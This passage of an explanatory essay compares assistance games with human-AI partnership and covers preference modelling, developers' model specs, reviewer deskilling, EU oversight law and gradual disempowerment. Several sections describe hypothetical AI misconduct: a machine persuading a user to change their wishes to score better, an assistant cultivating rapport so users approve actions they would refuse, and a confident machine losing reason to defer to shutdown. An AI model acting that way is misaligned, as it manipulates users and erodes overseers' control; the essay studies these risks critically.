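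A partner could begin with the same question, but the person might reply that they don't know, or ask why the city job scores so badly for free time. The assistant explains that the commute takes three hours a day, and together they think of asking the employer for two days a week at home. If that raised the score for free time to 6, the city job would be worth 8.4 or 7.2, depending on w. It would be the better job either way, so the person would no longer have to settle how much they care about money. The average would be 7.8, more than the machine could achieve by learning w exactly.

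The gain comes from finding a new option, and an assistance game could also include "suggest negotiating" among the machine's possible actions. But the simple game uses the person's reply only to learn about w, while a partner also uses it to correct the scores and the list of options. Partnership takes longer, so someone who already knows they want their evenings free would be better off with the single question.

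### Five differences

The table compares the basic assistance game with a partnership.

| | Assistance game | Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The person, before the work starts | Both work it out, and the person decides about their own affairs |
| What is uncertain? | Which goal the person has | Also whether the goal makes sense and what the options are |
| What does disagreement mean? | One side lacks information or has made a mistake | The two may also have different reasons or answer to different people |
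| What if the person simply agrees? | The machine becomes surer of its guess | The machine's proposal stands without any reasons from the person |
| What stops the machine from changing the person's wishes? | Nothing, because the model assumes they can't change | Only whatever limits the designers put on how it may persuade |

The two approaches differ most clearly when the person and the machine disagree. Suppose the job seeker wants the assistant to list a degree they never finished on their application. In an assistance game with this one person, the machine would check whether they really want this and whether it would help them. A partner could be certain that they want it and still object because it would deceive the employer. For an assistance game to produce the same objection, designers would have to include the employer's interests in the reward and decide how much weight to give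 them.

### Whether people have a utility function

Critics of assistance games doubt that there is a complete set of wishes for the machine to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses the term "preference matching" for the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. The paper rejects treating preferences as basic. For example, someone may prefer the local job because they have promised to look after a parent. If the parent moves away, that reason is gone, but a machine that had recorded only the preference would keep recommending the local job.

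In an assistance game, designers assume that the person has a utility function and use the person's behaviour to estimate it. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes can be ranked. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) calls the assumption that people have such a function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, and on this view there is no correct utility function to estimate.

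A well-known philosophical argument supports Berlin. Someone may find neither job better than the other, and still find neither better after the city employer offers another $500 a year. If the jobs had been equal in value, the extra $500 would have made the city job better. So it seems that neither job is better and they aren't equal either, which is impossible with a utility function.

Defenders can reply that the person is merely unsure of their own weights. The jobs are equal when w is about 0.56, so someone who knows only that their w is between 0.5 and 0.6 can't choose, with or without the $500. The person would hesitate in the same way under either explanation, so a machine can't tell which is true by watching. But the right help differs, because more questions may reveal a weight that exists, while a person without one has to make up their mind, and the assistant can only help them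 do that well.

A system can also avoid a single scale by scoring pay and free time separately and keeping both jobs on the list, since each is better in one respect. Spizzirri answers that someone must still choose. The system applies a hidden weighting, picks arbitrarily, or asks a person every time, which isn't practical for many decisions. This objection is weak for jobs, because people choose them rarely and expect to decide for themselves. It is stronger for Spizzirri's example of software that moderates online content, which has to weigh free expression against safety across many posts. A partnership has the same difficulty whenever the machine must act without time for discussion.

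The best general reply to the critics is that θ can describe more than tastes. It can describe a norm, such as never working on Sundays, by giving a very low value to any job with Sunday work. It can also describe a plan to stay near a parent for three years and then move, or wishes that change over time. The mathematics is therefore more flexible than the critics suggest, but two problems remain. First, many versions of θ fit the same behaviour. A person who takes the local job may value their evenings, be keeping a promise or be planning to leave next year, and each of these calls for different help later. Second, if wishes can change, designers have to decide which ones the machine should serve, and they can't get the answer from data about the person.

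### Wishes that a machine can change

According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly construct their preferences while interacting with AI, rather than only revealing them. A system judged only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express could therefore succeed by shaping what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem formally as a Dynamic Reward MDP. The machine's actions change the state of the world, as in ordinary planning models, but they can also change θ. The same event can therefore be good by the person's wishes on Monday and bad by Friday.

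Suppose the job seeker's w starts at 0.4. The machine can recommend the local job, or it can talk about money until w rises to 0.8 and the person chooses the city job.

| Scored by | Local job, wishes unchanged | City job, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The person's wishes at the start | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| The person's wishes at the end | 6.8 | 7.8 |

If the old and new wishes can be measured on the same scale, a machine that maximises satisfaction with the result should persuade the person. It would do even better by making them care only about pay, because the city job would then be worth 9.

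Scoring by the person's initial wishes removes this incentive, but it can hold people to wishes they no longer have. Suppose the person has a child during the year and comes to care more about money, without any influence from the machine. By their new wishes, the city job is worth 7.8 and the local job 5.6, yet the machine would still rank the local job higher. Designers could try to count only changes that the machine didn't cause, but they would need to estimate what the person would have wanted without it, which is hard for someone who talks to an assistant every day. A machine that avoided all influence could say very little, since even mentioning the commute may change what the person wants.

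The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment. Each can either permit undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing training methods may reward questionable influence when people's wishes can change.

Another problem is that a machine built for the basic assistance game models a person's wishes as fixed. If its advice made someone care more about money, it would treat their new choices as evidence of what they had always wanted. It would then become more confident in its estimate of their original wishes, even though that estimate had become less accurate.

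Spizzirri gives an example in which deference and influence reinforce each other. Developers train an assistant to get approval before it takes important actions. Because trusting users are easier to assist, the assistant becomes good at building rapport, and users then approve things they would otherwise have refused. Users approve every action, but the assistant has shaped the judgement they use to decide.

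A partnership is not inherently safer than serving uncertain wishes, because the person and the machine are meant to change each other's minds. It needs rules about how the machine may influence the person. For example, telling a job seeker how long the commute takes gives them a fact they can check and weigh. Repeatedly hinting that successful people live in the city may sway them just as much without giving them a better reason for their choice.

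### Whether a partner's opinions increase deference

A partner that argues and objects has more ways to influence people than a machine that only asks questions. Suppose 100 job seekers are choosing between a local job and a city job, with 50 leaning towards each. Suppose also that they switch as often as the statisticians in the coin-flip trial, who did so 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and about 7% of the time when it agreed. If an assistant favoured the city job, 30 of those leaning towards the local job would switch to it, and three or four would switch the other way. About 77 of the 100 would then choose the city job. People probably hold firmer views about their own lives than about statistical methods, so the real shift might be smaller.

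Asking questions also influences the person. A machine that asks only about pay and free time suggests that nothing else matters, and it still makes a recommendation at the end. If the person always defers, the machine in the assistance game steers them to the job that its starting probabilities favour, and the partner steers them to the job that it favours itself, so the machine's starting point determines the outcome under either design.

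Objections could also reduce deference. A partner might argue against its own proposal, or refuse to accept "sounds good" until the person gives a reason. The trial did not test this. A fair test would give some people an assistant that asks questions and then recommends an option, and give others an assistant that also argues and objects. A coin flip would decide which option each assistant recommends. If people in the second group followed the recommendation more often, the partnership would have increased deference.

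For now, partnership gives more reason for worry than for trust when people have no view of their own. The right to object protects only people who use it, and the statisticians often took no position. An assistance game can, in theory, adapt to this more directly, because its designers can model the person's tendency to defer and have the machine give less weight to their agreement. Partnership designers need an equivalent, such as having the machine withhold its opinion until the person has given theirs.

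### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, and both documents combine elements of partnership and of serving uncertain wishes. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced Anthropic's document, which the company uses in training. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of OpenAI's rules on October 29, 2026. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described.

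Both resemble an assistance game in how they work out what people want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, including goals and standards the user hasn't mentioned. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not more than necessary on simple tasks, much as LookOut weighed the value of a question against the interruption. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants its model to understand what people want instead of following their words literally. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes new guidance on using past conversations and memories as evidence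 of what a user wants.

OpenAI also sets a limit that the assistance game lacks. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. In an assistance game, a machine that is 95% sure may act on such a prediction if asking is too burdensome. Under OpenAI's rule, the prediction is a reason to raise the matter with the user, as a partner would.

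The rules on disagreement are also closer to partnership, though the two sides are not equals. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It may decline all or part of a task if it is open about doing so. On Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI similarly wants its model to warn people about a bad idea and then let them go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some limits that users can't remove.

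The companies differ more on whether a model should have aims of its own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about the people it works with and about the world. They also hope that where Claude understands ethics better than people do, it can help them understand it better. This is the most partner-like idea in either document, and it makes the influence of the model's opinions more important.

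Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. This standard resembles an assistance game in which θ includes people's wishes about their own habits. It is hard to apply to someone who already defers to the assistant, since the assistant may have shaped what they would endorse. OpenAI's principle of human agency goes beyond satisfying wishes. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which some users may not have asked for.

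Both companies try to limit how models influence people, as a partnership requires. Claude should change minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should be wary of promoting its own views. Askell and Carlsmith justify this by the number of people a model reaches. If the rates from the statisticians' trial held for a million job seekers, one model's preference would change the choices of about 265,000 of them, while a career adviser with 200 clients would change the choices of 53. OpenAI's model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

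A rule against volunteering opinions doesn't cover choices that are part of the work, such as which measure of farm productivity to use. An agent can leave those choices to the user only if it points them out.

The constitution's rule on human oversight is closer to a veto that designers keep out of the machine's calculations than to either design. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, for instance when someone with the proper authority tells it to stop, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. In the off-switch game, the machine loses its reason to defer as it grows more confident, and a partner might insist on being convinced first.

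Spizzirri counts written constitutions among the specifications that can fail, but argues that a specification becomes a trap only when it stops changing in response to what it governs. Both companies revise their documents, and OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new version. The company still makes the final decision. Users can change many of the default behaviours in their own conversations, but unlike a full partner, they can't renegotiate the model's role.

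A job seeker who asks "Which one should I take?" is asking for an opinion, so under either document the assistant could recommend the city job immediately. It could also first ask which job the person is leaning toward and why, which would add only one message to the conversation.

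## Keeping skill, responsibility and independent judgement in an organisation

A hospital or a bank uses the same system to make the same kind of decision thousands of times over several years. In that time, staff leave, the supplier updates the software, and people who rarely decide without the system may get worse at doing so. The organisation therefore has to settle who may overrule the system, how much time reviewers get, how often people work without the system, how to check whether reviewers really examine its output, and whether every team should use the same model.

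### Authority and time

A reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system without first asking a manager. If reviewers have to justify every override in writing but can approve with one click, the extra work pushes them towards approval.

A person with authority over a system can also do harm if they lack information. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the reading the operators relied on suggested there was plenty. They shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had correctly started, and over a third of the uranium core melted. A sensible rule would let one person stop an action or move the system to a safe state, but require two people to turn off a safeguard.

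Ben Green, a professor of public policy, notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who oversee algorithms often have tight schedules and many cases. If a proper review takes six minutes, a reviewer with seven working hours can do 70 a day. An employer who assigns 200 has allowed about two minutes for each. It would be more honest to have the reviewer check 70 well-chosen cases and record that nobody reviewed the other 130.

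### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors can show whether reviewers look, but a single test gives only a rough answer. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, or 60%. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

so the result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 46% to 74%. If the real work contains 20 serious errors a month, between 5 and 11 of them are getting through.

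Fifty planted errors are enough to show that a reviewer catches some errors but misses many, but too few to track changes in performance. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50 in one quarter and 25 out of 50 in the next, the drop could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the organisation would need about 390 planted errors in each period. A team of 20 could reach that total if each member reviewed 20, so these tests are better for judging a team's working conditions than for ranking its members.

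Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble real ones, because obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are. The best source is probably the system's own past mistakes, including cases where it failed to give a warning. If managers punish reviewers for missing planted errors, reviewers will hunt for them and reject good work to be safe.

### Using more than one model

A second model can provide another check. If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, and much of the benefit is lost. An organisation can measure the correlation on old cases before it pays a second supplier. Giving teams different models also keeps one model's bias from affecting every analysis, and makes it easier to drop a supplier. However, using two models doubles the testing,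 and staff have to spend time on cases where the models disagree.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while software marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to this rate when doctors who regularly used such software worked without it.

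A study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI software with 648 from the three months after. Sánchez reports that the detection rate of the 19 doctors fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have missed more. The drop was larger at centres that had started with higher rates, which surprised Budzyń and colleagues. Chance tends to produce this pattern, because a centre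 that has had an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study in Norway, found no clear loss of skill. Its 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using the AI software, while using it, and after giving it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The last column compares the odds of finding one after the doctors gave up the software with the odds before they started using it, adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

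| | Before | With software | After | Odds ratio, after to before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the software, since it did not measurably help them. The less experienced Norwegians had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase,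 which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues that is closer to the Polish one, because it followed unassisted examinations after the software came into use. Detection rates did not decline over three years, though these doctors too may have improved with time. In another experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software's marks might search less thoroughly without them, but nobody has shown that this caused the drop in Poland.

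A few months with such software may weaken unassisted performance, but the evidence is mixed. Longer use could weaken it further. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. As Elish recounts, two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft. Loss of skill is one proposed explanation for the error, though a single accident can't confirm it.

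An organisation that wants to be able to work without its system should schedule unassisted work and record the results. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more examinations per hundred with the software, so they would miss some when practising without it. The experienced doctors gained no measurable benefit from the software. Doctors could practise spotting polyps on recorded cases with known answers, at no risk to patients, but this wouldn't train them to handle the instrument. How often people need to practise is unknown. A clinic would need about 800 unassisted examinations in each period, far more than one doctor is likely to do, to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%.

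### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias.

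These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Under the same amendment, employers must take measures to support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

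Article 14's clause on automation bias is weak because being aware of the bias does little by itself, as one of the experiments with warnings showed. The article also does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The EU AI Act has a stronger rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. It matters that the checks are separate. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, 16% get past both, but 40% do if the second person always goes along with the first.

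### Oversight as cover, and misplaced blame

Green (2021) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. On this view, a human check also makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it could not otherwise defend. When the software does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

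That employee is in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, headlines cited human error, although managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. After the Air France crash, American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

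Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Blame seems to fall on operators most easily when a failure is sudden and public and they appear to have been in control, as someone with a formal veto but only two minutes per case would.

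Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a poor check is better than none. The physicians with the failing heart-sound classifier still rejected most of its wrong answers. When a person can reverse decisions, those affected also have someone to appeal to. Green would keep human oversight, but an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could adopt the system.

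Evidence about a new system often appears only once people have used it, though a limited trial with planted errors would avoid much of this problem. Public approval is also easier to arrange for a welfare office than for a private bank, and Green's proposal concerns government.

A fair reply to Elish is that operators do make mistakes. By Elish's own account, the Air France pilots should at first have had the knowledge and time to recover. Spreading responsibility across designers, managers and regulators may also let everyone escape it. Elish accepts that people rather than machines should be accountable, and that automation has made flying much safer, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the system designers' errors.

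Planted errors could also help decide who is responsible for a missed error. If trained reviewers with the same screen and two minutes miss 40% of a certain kind of error, a reviewer who misses one has done about as well as expected, and whoever set the two-minute limit should be held responsible. If colleagues catch 98%, the reviewer has more to explain. Defenders of oversight would give reviewers more time and authority, while Green would make the agency prove its case first. Both changes need data on how often reviewers miss errors, and lawmakers could require agencies to collect it under rules like Article 14.

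### Many small handovers

The same thing may happen to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of economies and governments even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Organisations would hand over work and decisions one at a time, because the machine was better or cheaper and competitors were doing the same, and each handover might be reasonable.

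One argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their labour. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials can't ignore them completely. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, a government would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can neglect citizens they barely tax. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

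Remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight as a possible measure but expect it to be mostly a stopgap, because the more value is lost by following such a rule, the more a company gains by evading it.

Much of this argument is about machines replacing labour, and deference is only one part of it. Deference matters most to whether people could reverse the process. Suppose that each year 10% of the decisions people still make pass to machines. If none ever come back, people make 35% of the decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty. If 5% of the machines' decisions return to people each year, the human share settles at

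5 / (10 + 5) = 33%

These rates are invented, but they show why skill matters. An organisation can't easily take back work that none of its staff know how to do.

Delegating decisions doesn't have to mean losing control of them. Someone who hires an accountant still decides how to spend the money, and a company could automate 99% of its decisions and keep the few that set its direction. But the company keeps control only if the people making those few decisions still form their own view. A board that chooses among options an AI has written, using a summary by the same AI, has less control than it appears to.

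Earlier automation mostly raised living standards and people found new work, which is another reason for some reassurance. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, which AI may take as well. Their comparison with oil states is less convincing. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers, at least while it still needs people to staff those institutions.

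*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because mass unemployment, for instance, might lead to strikes or laws that slow AI down long before people lost the power to strike or legislate. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies enriched by AI to use their money against such laws. The pressures they describe are real, but their claim that the loss of power would be permanent is based on reasoning and historical parallels, not measurements.

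One proposal is to track AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. High figures would prove that people had delegated to AI, but not that they had lost control. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a researcher at Anthropic, suggests measuring skill decay, lock-in to particular tools and how easily people can take back control. These measures are more closely related to loss of control.

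A public agency could run one of its services without AI for a week and see what fails. Researchers could collect cases in which officials or customers objected to an AI system's decision and count how often the objection changed it. They could also check whether companies with strict human review lose business to those without. The case that gradual disempowerment is a risk is weaker if services keep running, objections change decisions and careful companies survive, and much stronger if agencies can no longer run the service themselves.
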